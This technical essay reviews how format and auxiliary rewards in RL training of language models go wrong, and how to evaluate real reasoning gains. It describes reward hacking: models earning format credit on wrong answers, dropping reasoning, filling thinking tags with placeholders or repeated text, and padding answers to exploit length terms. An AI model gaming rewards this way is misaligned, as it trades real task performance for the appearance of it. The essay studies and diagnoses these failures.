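By about step 1,000, the training score had reached 0.50, but the share of held-out questions the agent answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The agent scored about 88% for grounding its answers in the search results and made only about one search per question, so it looked efficient by those measures. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the maximum response length, so truncation is unlikely to be the root cause.

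The repaired reward was

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B,$$

where $B$ is the sum of the other four terms and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The factor in front of $B$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.17 for an F1 score of 0.3 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the agent then stopped collecting reward for good behavior at the expense of accuracy. One drawback is that malformed commands now cost nothing in an episode that ends with a completely wrong answer.

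Verma prefers this smooth factor to an on-off switch partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO uses only the reward's value and never differentiates it. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the factor takes two values and works like a switch, so the smoothness matters only when an answer can be partly right.

### Dropping the reasoning when the rule allows it

In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model can choose its format. Their strict rule required a thinking section followed by an answer section with a boxed result. Their permissive rule also accepted several alternating sections, or an answer section alone. They report that every run with the permissive rule ended with the model writing only the answer section.

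The table gives each model's accuracy under the strict rule, then under the permissive one. The datasets are GSM8K (grade-school word problems), rStar-Coder (programming problems), ReClor (questions about logical arguments), and Planning-Mystery (planning puzzles).

| Task | Gemma-3 4B | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Yi 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.4 / 73.1 | 94.6 / 86.4 | 92.4 / 85.5 | 86.2 / 82.9 | 89.5 / 84.8 | 85.1 / 83.8 |
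| rStar-Coder | 55.8 / 53.5 | 76.1 / 72.3 | 73.2 / 73.6 | 64.1 / 59.2 | 74.0 / 72.6 | 68.3 / 63.7 |
| ReClor | 73.2 / 69.4 | 85.5 / 81.2 | 80.1 / 73.8 | 78.3 / 72.7 | 81.0 / 76.5 | 68.4 / 65.1 |
| Planning-Mystery | 58.3 / 55.9 | 81.2 / 76.5 | 77.5 / 73.8 | 74.9 / 70.6 | 76.8 / 77.3 | 71.2 / 67.7 |

The strict rule did better in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and its average lead across all 24 was 3.6 points. The paper's caption calls these results mixed, but its text says the strict rule did better on GSM8K with every model. That claim is wrong for Gemma-3 4B, which did slightly better with the permissive rule.

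The models probably did not stop reasoning altogether, since a model with 7 billion parameters is unlikely to solve 85.5% of GSM8K without any working. Sanyal and colleagues also print three answers that Qwen-2.5 7B gave after training with the permissive rule. Two contain working inside the answer section, and the third is a bare number. All three are wrong, while the model trained with the strict rule solved the same problems. The models had clearly dropped the thinking tags, but they had moved some of their reasoning into the answer section.

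The reward values help explain why. An accepted format earned 3 and any other format −4, while a correct answer earned 3 and a wrong one −5. If a thinking section raises accuracy by 7 percentage points, it adds 0.07 × 8 = 0.56 to the average reward. But more tags create more chances for a mistake, and a model that breaks the longer format 8 percentage points more often loses the same amount, 0.08 × 7 = 0.56. Early in training, when formatting mistakes are common, leaving out the section can easily earn more.

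The prompts may also explain part of the difference. The strict prompt instructed the model to think first, while the permissive one allowed it to think if it did not feel comfortable answering. Sanyal and colleagues changed the prompt and the reward at the same time, but they attribute the change in behavior to the reward.

The signs of this failure are an empty or missing thinking section, shorter responses and falling accuracy. A model that puts its reasoning in the answer section needs no repair unless its accuracy falls, in which case the simplest remedy is to require the thinking section, as the strict rule does.

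In one comparison, keeping the model close to its starting point also prevented the shortcut. Sanyal and colleagues penalized KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The model learned the short format and reached a high reward with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, but not with 0.3. They plot reward and length for these runs but not accuracy, so the stronger penalty may have limited useful learning as well.

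### Whether the easiest format always wins

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that training follows the easiest path to a reward. To test this, they rewarded three formats at once: a boxed answer, a boxed answer inside answer tags, and the full structure with a thinking section. A response with the full structure received all three rewards. When the rewards were equal, the models learned to box the answer within 200 to 300 steps, then to add the answer tags, and finally to produce the full structure.

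This order is weaker evidence than it seems because every response with the full structure also contains a box. Boxes therefore can't be rarer than full structures, whichever one the optimizer reinforces.

The paper is also inconsistent about the outcome. According to its introduction, the models never learned the full structure, but the results section and the caption of its plots describe them learning it last. In another test, the rewards for the three formats were 1, 2 and 4. According to the abstract, the loss of the thinking format persisted despite the larger reward, but the results section describes the answer tags and the full structure improving together after the first 150 to 200 steps. The results section is more detailed, and according to it, models can learn the complex format when it receives a larger reward.

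The clearest support comes from a test in which a response could satisfy only one of the three formats, each with the same reward. Every run settled on the plain box, and the other formats never improved. But this may reflect how often the models produced each format at the start, since training cannot reinforce a format that never appears. The published pattern for the full structure also allows no line break between the two sections and nothing between the box and the closing tag, so a response that looks normal could fail it.

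### A strict rule that punishes correct answers

Requiring a format can backfire if the model has not learned it yet. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. It compared a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones with a version that gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by leaving out the box around the final answer.

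With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer but no more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. With the plain reward, average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen.

The penalty, like any gate at −1, ranks a correct answer without a box below a wrong answer with one. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, a base model boxes two wrong ones and leaves six unboxed, one of which is correct. GRPO gives each wrong boxed answer an advantage of +1.73 and the correct unboxed answer −0.58. This fits Llama's failure, because many base models follow such constraints poorly at first. It fits Qwen's later decline less well, and Zeng and colleagues do not isolate the cause of that decline.

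To fix this, they dropped the penalty and rewarded any correct answer the checker could find. They also used simpler prompts for the weaker models, because complex ones often made training unstable.

Fine-tuning a model to teach it the format before reinforcement learning can lower the maximum accuracy it reaches. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Both versions started well ahead of the base model but peaked at a lower accuracy, and the drop was larger after 500 steps. If a model needs fine-tuning only to learn the format, a brief round is safer.

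Other work partly supports the case against format rewards, suggesting that they are often unnecessary but not that they do harm. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used no format reward. Its checker gave 1 if the text between the answer tags matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and the base model quickly learned the tags from that reward alone. In *InftyThink+* (2026), the model reasons in rounds, and a parser passes a summary from each round to the next. The paper argues that a separate format reward would be largely redundant, because a broken format already ends the attempt without an answer, and that it might favor template matching over better reasoning.

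However, DeepSeek successfully trained R1-Zero from a base model with equally weighted rewards for correctness and format. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) used a similar format reward of 1 or 0. Lu and colleagues found that training with varied prompt templates collapsed sooner without format rewards.

These results are compatible with Llama's collapse, because the penalty ranks a correct but malformed answer below a wrong but well-formed one, which two equal rewards need not do. R1-Zero also started from a 671-billion-parameter model, which probably followed the format more reliably than Llama-3.1-8B. Zeng and colleagues tested one penalty on two models, so their result is best read as a warning about harsh penalties on models that often break the format. Lu and colleagues' limit on text after the box could also cause early collapse, which supports this reading.

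### Tags filled with empty or repeated text

A model can satisfy a rule that requires a thinking section without putting any reasoning in it. *Logic-RL* (2025), which trained models on logic puzzles about characters' identities, reports that models exploited an early version of its rule in several ways. Some skipped the thinking section or put their reasoning in the answer section. Others restated the question or wrote phrases such as "thinking process here" instead of reasoning. The prompt illustrated the format with the words "reasoning process here", so the filler may have started as an imitation of that placeholder.

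*Logic-RL* responded with a stricter rule: each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the thinking had to contain real reasoning, and the conclusion had to be readable. Software can easily count tags and check their order, but it is much harder to test whether the reasoning is real. Leaving placeholder text out of the prompt would at least remove one phrase the model could copy.

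Repeated text is easier to measure. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a penalty based on how often sequences of five tokens recur. Counting words instead of tokens for illustration, a sentence of 12 different words repeated ten times contains 116 five-word sequences, of which only 12, or about 10%, are distinct. In ordinary prose, nearly all would be distinct.

In the same report, a response with an invalid thinking section gets −1, even if its answer is correct. Wrong answers get between −1 and −0.5, so breaking the format never scores higher than answering wrongly.

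A repetition penalty doesn't catch empty text that contains no repetition, such as a three-word placeholder or random gibberish. Mistral-7B's responses often ran into the length limit, and when Zeng and colleagues read them, they found gibberish in an incoherent mixture of languages.

*SAIL-RL* (2025) instead scores the content of the thinking section. It trains models that handle images as well as text to decide when a problem needs thinking, with the reward

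$$R = \alpha\,(J \cdot T \cdot A) + (1-\alpha)\,F.$$

Here $J$ scores the decision whether to think, $T$ the quality of the thinking, $A$ the answer and $F$ the format. If the thinking is empty or irrelevant, $T$ is 0, so the product is also 0 even if the answer is correct. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a correct, well-formatted guess after empty thinking would earn 0.1 instead of 1.

The paper goes too far in saying that this removes any possibility of earning reward through shortcuts. The format reward is not part of the product, so a model can still earn it on problems it cannot solve. The reward also depends on a judgment of what counts as good thinking, and language-model judges make mistakes, such as accepting an answer whose boxes were empty.

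### Extra rewards that made answers longer and worse

Reward terms added to discourage lazy answers can themselves lead a model to produce empty text. Pradipta's bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, compared three rewards on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 1,000 GSM8K training problems and five runs per reward. All three rewards gave zero to a response that broke the format.

| Reward terms | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
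|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format | 48.4% | 287 |
| Also length and repetition | 22.8% | 412 |
| Also length, repetition and words that mark steps | 29.9% | 385 |

Nearly every response used the tags correctly under all three rewards, so format compliance did not reflect the 26-point spread in accuracy. Three of the five runs in the middle row collapsed. Pradipta found that the models had learned to exploit the length term with wordy responses that contained little.

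The length term dominated all-wrong groups even though its weight was only 0.1. For a wrong answer, the term rises from −0.9 for an empty response to −0.1 for one of 500 tokens. Suppose all six answers in a group are wrong, five have 250 tokens and one has 500. After weighting, the long answer scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 more than the others on this term. If only 40% of its three-word sequences are distinct, the repetition term subtracts 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. GRPO still turns the remaining 0.01 into an advantage of +2.24 for the long answer and −0.45 for each of the others.

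The thesis ran each reward five times, more than most of the larger studies report, but it covers only one small model and one dataset. It also changed several reward terms at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the damage. One of its findings contradicts the others. With the most complex reward, nearly all responses contained words that mark steps, and about half of those responses were reportedly correct, but overall accuracy was only 29.9%.

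Part of the gain from the simplest reward may also come from better formatting. Zeng and colleagues measured 55.7% on GSM8K for the same base model before any training, which is higher than the best trained result in the thesis, though they used a different prompt and sampling method. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the narrow conclusion that models with near-perfect formatting can differ widely in accuracy than for Pradipta's general case for simple rewards.

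### Readings that tell the failures apart

No single measurement identifies all of these failures, but a few together usually can. The table shows invented measurements for five cases at the start and end of a run. "Distinct sequences" is the share of five-word sequences in a response that do not repeat an earlier one.

| Reading | Healthy run | Format credit only | Reasoning dropped | Correct answers punished | Repeated filler |
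|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed answers | 70% → 98% | 70% → 99% | 90% → 99% | 20% → 60% | 90% → 99% |
| Accuracy among well-formed answers | 30% → 50% | 2% → 2% | 45% → 40% | 10% → 3% | 45% → 38% |
| All-wrong groups | 40% → 20% | 90% → 90% | 25% → 30% | 80% → 85% | 25% → 32% |
| Average length in tokens | 300 → 500 | 300 → 280 | 400 → 150 | 300 → 1,500 | 400 → 900 |
| Distinct sequences | 96% → 94% | 96% → 93% | 96% → 97% | 96% → 60% | 96% → 30% |
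| What a reader finds | Working that leads to the answer | Tidy but wrong solutions | Answers with little or no working | At first, correct answers without a box | The same sentences over and over |

When format compliance is high but accuracy stays near zero and many groups contain only wrong answers, the model is probably earning format credit on problems it can't solve. When compliance is high but responses get shorter and accuracy slowly falls, the model may have dropped its reasoning. Filling the tags with short placeholders produces almost the same metrics, so distinguishing the two requires reading the text inside the tags. It also helps to log the length of the thinking section separately from the total length, because if the reasoning has only moved to the answer section, the thinking section shrinks much more than the total.

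Longer responses without better accuracy may result from the format penalty or from problems that are too hard. They appeared when Llama-3.1-8B trained with the penalty, but Zeng and colleagues also saw them when Mistral-7B trained without one on problems that were too hard for it. A more lenient parser can distinguish the two causes. If 2% of answers earn the full reward but 10% are correct under the lenient parser, the format rule is denying full reward to most correct answers. If both figures are 2%, the problems are probably too hard.

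Truncation can look like a format failure, because a response that hits the token limit ends before it reaches the boxed answer. In Verma's first run on an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response. With a limit of 1,024, only about 3% were cut off, and the model learned the task. To detect this problem, Zeng and colleagues track the share of truncated responses and the average length of those that end on their own. For most of their models, the truncated share stayed below 5%. This share is worth checking before changing the format rule.

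Accuracy among well-formed answers can mislead while the share of well-formed answers is changing. Suppose a model starts with 20% of its answers well-formed and half of those correct, so 10% of all its answers are well-formed and correct. If it later formats every answer properly and gets 30% right, accuracy among well-formed answers has fallen from 50% to 30%, but the share of all answers that are well-formed and correct has tripled. Accuracy among well-formed answers usually falls in such cases because they now include answers to harder problems.

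Diversity between responses needs to be measured separately from repetition within each one, because a model can write one fluent paragraph and reuse it for every problem. Comparing the thinking sections from different problems exposes this. Some overlap is normal, since many solutions open the same way, but long identical passages in responses to unrelated problems are a strong sign of filler.

A person has to read enough samples to catch uncommon failures. If 5% of responses contain filler, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Part of the sample should come from responses with high advantages, because the optimizer is making those more common.

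## Testing whether the model reasons better or only formats better

If an evaluation counts unparseable answers as wrong, its result is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{accuracy} = q \times u,$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the parser can read and $u$ is the share of those that are correct. Accuracy can rise because the model solves more problems or because software can read more of its answers.

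For example, suppose the parser can read 44% of a model's answers before training, and 52% of those are correct. After training, it can read 98%, and 55% of those are correct. Accuracy rises from 0.44 × 0.52 = 0.23 to 0.98 × 0.55 = 0.54. If $u$, the share of parseable answers that are correct, had stayed at 52%, better formatting alone would have raised accuracy to 0.51. So about nine tenths of the gain comes from better formatting. An evaluation that dropped unparseable answers would have shown a rise from 52% to 55%.

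Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) use the same identity in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* and call it descriptive, not causal. The identity splits a gain into two parts, but neither $q$ nor $u$ counts the correct answers that the parser missed.

### Correct answers hidden among the unparseable ones

The table shows two invented models that fit the example above. Each gives 100 answers before and after training.

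| | Parseable | Parseable and correct | Unparseable but correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before training | 44 | 23 | 31 | 54 |
| Model B before training | 44 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Either model after training | 98 | 54 | 0 | 54 |

Model A solved 54 problems all along and only learned where to write the answer. Model B went from solving 29 problems to solving 54. Both models have the same values of $q$ and $u$, so under the identity, parsing accounts for nine tenths of the gain in each case. That is misleading for model B, because 25 of the 31 points it gained came from newly correct answers. We can distinguish the two models only by reading their unparseable answers.

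Accuracy among parseable answers can also fall while the overall score rises, if the model starts correctly formatting its answers to harder problems. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math and counted an answer only if it was correct and in the required tags. The score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share of answers with the tags rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Dividing the score by that share shows that accuracy among tagged answers fell from 54% to 33%.

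### Scoring the same answers with different extractors

A direct way to find the hidden answers is to score each response twice, once with a strict extractor that accepts an answer only in the required format and once with a lenient one that also searches the rest of the response. Chang and colleagues did this on GSM8K with models that had to write the final answer after four hash marks. If no answer followed the hash marks, their lenient extractor took the last number in the response. The table shows accuracy before and after 100 steps of GRPO.

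| Model | Strict, before | Strict, after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | +31.3 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | +13.9 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | +19.8 | +4.1 |

Two people who didn't know which model wrote each response also judged which answer each response in a sample settled on. By their judgments, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained between 2 and 5 points, close to the lenient figure. The sample was small, so the 95% interval is wide, from −27 to +30 points. It rules out a gain of 64 points but doesn't show whether the model improved.

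Better formatting can look like better reasoning, and the size of this effect depends on how familiar the model is with the format. When Chang and colleagues changed the required answer format from hash marks to a box, in both the prompt and the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain under strict scoring fell from 69.1 points to 6.9, because the model already boxed many of its answers. SmolLM2 followed neither format well at first and gained about 30 points with each.

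A lenient extractor can be wrong too. In a small 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, three extractors scored the same 500 GSM8K responses. A language-model judge, which had agreed with a person on 48 of 50 labels, found that 28.0% of the final answers were correct. Converting the published error counts into accuracy gives:

| Extractor | Accuracy | Correct answers missed | Wrong answers accepted |
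|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags only | 9.2% | 96 | 2 |
| Last number in the response | 26.6% | 12 | 5 |
| Correct number anywhere in the response | 38.4% | 5 | 57 |

The most lenient extractor gives credit for a number that appears in the working but isn't the final answer. Taking the last number in the response comes closest to the judge's figure, but it fails on a response that ends with "so Mike pays $3 every 7 days" because it extracts the 7. A lenient extractor should therefore look for a stated final answer, and a person should check a sample of the answers it extracts.

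### Gains on benchmarks outside the training domain

The choice of extractor can also distort evidence that math training improves a model's general abilities. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, tested this on multiple-choice questions using published models from before and after reinforcement learning. Lyu scored the same responses to 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge with five extractors. With two public extractors that read only the box, a trained Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points. With Lyu's own extractor, which also accepts answers stated in the text, it gained 9.8. A third public extractor showed a gain of 1.0, and a fourth, which looks for a line starting with "Answer:", showed a loss of 1.8.

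Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the gain measured with public extractors disappeared under Lyu's extractor. The figure was 77% when language models independently read the responses. The untrained models mostly stated their answers in the text, while the trained models more often put them in a box. With a prompt to box the answer, 79% of the gain still disappeared.

The 82% is not an estimate for published results, because Lyu generated the responses with new prompts and applied box-reading extractors to benchmarks whose developers do not use them. The figure was only 2% for one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, trained with the recipe from *DAPO*, because the untrained model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. On ordinary math benchmarks, models boxed about 96% of their readable answers both before and after training, so the choice of extractor made little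 difference.

### Training on format alone

Training a model with a reward that ignores correctness is another way to measure how much formatting contributes. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, gave a reward of 1 if the response had the right format, including an answer that SymPy could parse, and 0 otherwise. For about 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast as with a reward for correct answers. Xin and colleagues attribute over 85% of the total improvement to this early phase. The format-only run then stopped improving, even when training continued past 100 steps.

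The table shows average accuracy on three math benchmarks. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Before | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
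| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 58% |
| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

The format reward helped the Qwen and DeepSeek models most. DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 1.0% to 27.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, without any reward for correct answers. Its low starting score therefore probably reflected unreadable output more than an inability to solve the problems. Mathstral-7B, which started at 51.4%, gained only 0.6 points.

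Xin and colleagues then added a reward for medium-length responses, which raised the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 56.8, compared with 53.0 for the correctness reward. They conclude that this combination achieves more than 90% of the performance of correctness training on every model. That percentage compares final scores, which include what the model could do before training. The combination achieves 78% of the gain from correctness training on the 72-billion-parameter model and 85% on OctoThinker. Its best single result is 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.7% for the correctness reward, a difference of four problems out of 30.

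Short runs can exaggerate the role of format because models learn it first. Du and colleagues found that most of the internal changes from training occurred within 50 steps and mainly affected features for formatting, such as line breaks and answer delimiters. When they trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient grader that ignored the tags, so better formatting cannot explain the gain.

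Training on format alone can also greatly reduce accuracy. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a reward for using answer tags raised the share of well-formed answers from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy based on the last number fell from 0.228 to 0.025. This was a single run with 100 training problems and 50 evaluation problems, but the fall is too large and too steady to be noise. When the reward weighted correctness at 0.7 and format at 0.3, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and the share of well-formed answers rose from 0.390 to 0.838.

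### Rewards that have nothing to do with the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found gains from even less sensible rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the correctness reward with one of several alternatives. One rewarded any response with a non-empty box. Another rewarded responses at random, with probability one half. A third rewarded only answers that matched a wrong label. A fourth, less extreme reward went to answers that matched the most common of 64 the model had given before training.

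The middle column of the table shows the gain on MATH-500 over their starting score of 49.4%. Other evaluations of the same untrained model, including the one by Zeng and colleagues in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, give about 64%. The last column shows the gain over that higher baseline.

| Reward | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | +14.5 |
| Most common answer | +27.1 | +12.5 |
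| Wrong answer | +24.1 | +9.5 |
| Random | +21.4 | +6.8 |
| Any boxed answer | +13.8 | −0.8 |

Measured against the higher baseline, the gain from the correctness reward is half as large, and the gain from the format reward disappears. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the settings that give the untrained model 64% might also raise the trained models' scores. The final score also depends on when training stops. The format run scored 71.4% at step 150, well above either baseline, but fell to 63.2% by step 300.

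The gains also depended on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when the reward was based on correct answers, and the spurious rewards nearly always left Llama and OLMo models' performance about the same or made it worse.

### How a useless reward can raise accuracy

Shao and colleagues' main explanation is that training made a useful habit, writing Python code, more common. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with the format reward or the spurious rewards, it wrote code in at least about 90% of responses.

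One test forced Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because code does not help that model. When the format reward applied only to responses without Python, it no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. So rewarding boxed answers seems to have improved this model largely by encouraging it to write code.

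Writing code more often explains only part of the gain. With random rewards, the share of responses with code reached 95.6%. If responses with code and responses without it had each stayed as accurate as before, that increase would have added about 10 points, less than half of the 21.4-point gain.

A random reward can favor some habits even though GRPO's advantages then average zero for every kind of response. Shao and colleagues point to clipping as an explanation, since it limits how far an update can usefully move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. Clipping therefore tends to favor what the model already does often. Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably help, and results varied by chance between runs.

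Other work supports the idea that the algorithm itself can produce such a drift. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on two equally good actions and found that training favored the one that was more likely at the start, while a simpler policy-gradient method did not have this effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. However, clipping doesn't account for the gains from format. Xin and colleagues turned it off in a run with format and length rewards, and the average was still 55.0.

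A more troubling explanation is that Qwen models saw the test problems before reinforcement learning, which then helps them recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how spurious rewards might activate memorized shortcuts in the model. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, the format, wrong-answer and random rewards each added about 10 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the alternatives to the correctness reward changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But Xin and colleagues report considerable gains from format and length rewards on newer problems too, so contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

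*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relates such conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task. This fits the differences between model families, because a reward that carries no information about the answer can only bring out what the model already does.

### Why format training helps one model and ruins another

A format reward reinforces whatever well-formed responses have in common. If the model often solves problems but writes the answers in the wrong place, the reward trains it to put them where the parser can find them. The reward can also raise true accuracy if responses that follow the format are more likely to be correct. The increase in code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses suggests that this happened with that model.

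The same reward does harm if the easiest well-formed responses are usually wrong. Suppose a model works through a problem 80% of the time, and 30% of those responses are correct and 30% are well-formed. The other 20% of the time it answers immediately, and 4% of those responses are correct and 90% are well-formed. Overall, 25% of its answers are correct and 42% are well-formed. A format reward favors immediate answers, and if the model comes to answer immediately every time, its accuracy falls from 25% to 4%. These invented figures resemble the collapse of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, although the published results do not show whether that model had stopped working through problems.

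The write-up of that experiment offers a different explanation, that the reward no longer protects accuracy once every response in a group is well-formed. But accuracy had already fallen from 0.228 to 0.060 by step 20, when 3% of responses were still malformed. The lack of malformed responses can explain why accuracy never recovered, but probably not why it fell so quickly.

### Audits of understated baselines

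A low starting score makes any training method look better. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures or standardized evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. The likely causes of the low starting scores were parsing, format instructions, sampling temperature, the limit on response length and a lack of worked examples in the prompt.

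Their comparison shows that the evidence for these methods was weak, but not that the methods don't work. Testing that would require evaluating the trained models under the same improved settings, and many of those models had not been released. Chandak and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish model weights and individual responses. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that many recent claims in the field fail to generalize under careful re-evaluation.

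### An evaluation that separates the two

The evaluator should test the starting model before training, using a good prompt and a lenient answer extractor. In Chang and colleagues' tests, rephrasing the format instruction raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%, and adding one example raised it to 55.5%. Training then added 20 and 17 points respectively, instead of the 64 it added with the original prompt. The evaluator should also use the developer's recommended temperature and allow enough tokens for the model to finish.

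The untrained and trained models should answer the same problems with the same prompts, and a strict and a lenient extractor should score all the responses. If the strict score rises much more than the lenient one, most of the gain is in formatting. Saving the responses lets researchers add another extractor later without rerunning the models. Lyu also recommends naming the extractor behind every result and reporting how many of the untrained model's answers it can extract.

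The final evaluation should not rely on the parser used in training, because the model has had thousands of attempts to adapt to it. In the small Qwen experiment, a reward based on answer tags raised tag-based accuracy from 0.100 to 0.270. But the share of well-formed answers also rose, from 0.417 to 0.890, and by the identity this accounts for at least two thirds of the accuracy gain.

A replacement that requires another format can be unfair to the trained model. Before training, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses put the answer after four hash marks when asked to. After Chang and colleagues trained the model to use boxes, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs. The model mostly kept using boxes, so the independent extractor should accept an answer in either format.

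The evaluation also needs problems written after the model's training data ends and, for code, more thorough tests than those used in training. New problems alone are not enough, because a gain on them can still come from formatting. On 500 newly generated arithmetic problems, Chang and colleagues measured a gain of 87.0 points for a Qwen model with strict scoring, but 0.4 points with another answer extractor. The test set must also be large enough to detect the small gain that may remain once formatting is taken out. With 500 problems and accuracy around 55%, the difference between two independent scores has a margin of error of about 6 points. Comparing the models problem by problem usually narrows this margin.

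Pass@k then shows whether training made new problems solvable or made existing successes more reliable. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, judged by its most likely answer. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them with one random sample and all 29 within 64 samples. Training had therefore made correct answers more likely on problems the model could already sometimes solve. Some of the untrained model's successes may have been lucky guesses, since 64 attempts give it many chances at a short numerical answer.

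Pass@k should also use the lenient extractor. With up to 256 samples per problem, Chang and colleagues found that training raised the share of problems solved at least once by 3.3 points under strict scoring but lowered it by 0.5 points under a more flexible checker. Comparing several values of k can reveal a loss of variety among samples, as with the lower pass@16 scores under the pass-rate reward.

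The whole experiment then needs repeating on another model family, preferably one without Qwen's habits. A method that works on Qwen2.5-Math but fails on Llama or OLMo may only be bringing out behavior that Qwen had already learned.

Finally, a second run from the same starting model should reward format alone, with the same data and number of steps. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the correctness reward scored 15.3 points higher on MATH-500 than the one trained with the format reward. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, the difference for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 1.4 points across three benchmarks. Format training can also destroy accuracy, which would make an ordinary correctness run look impressive by comparison. A designer should therefore compare the correctness run with the better of the format-only run and the well-prompted starting model.
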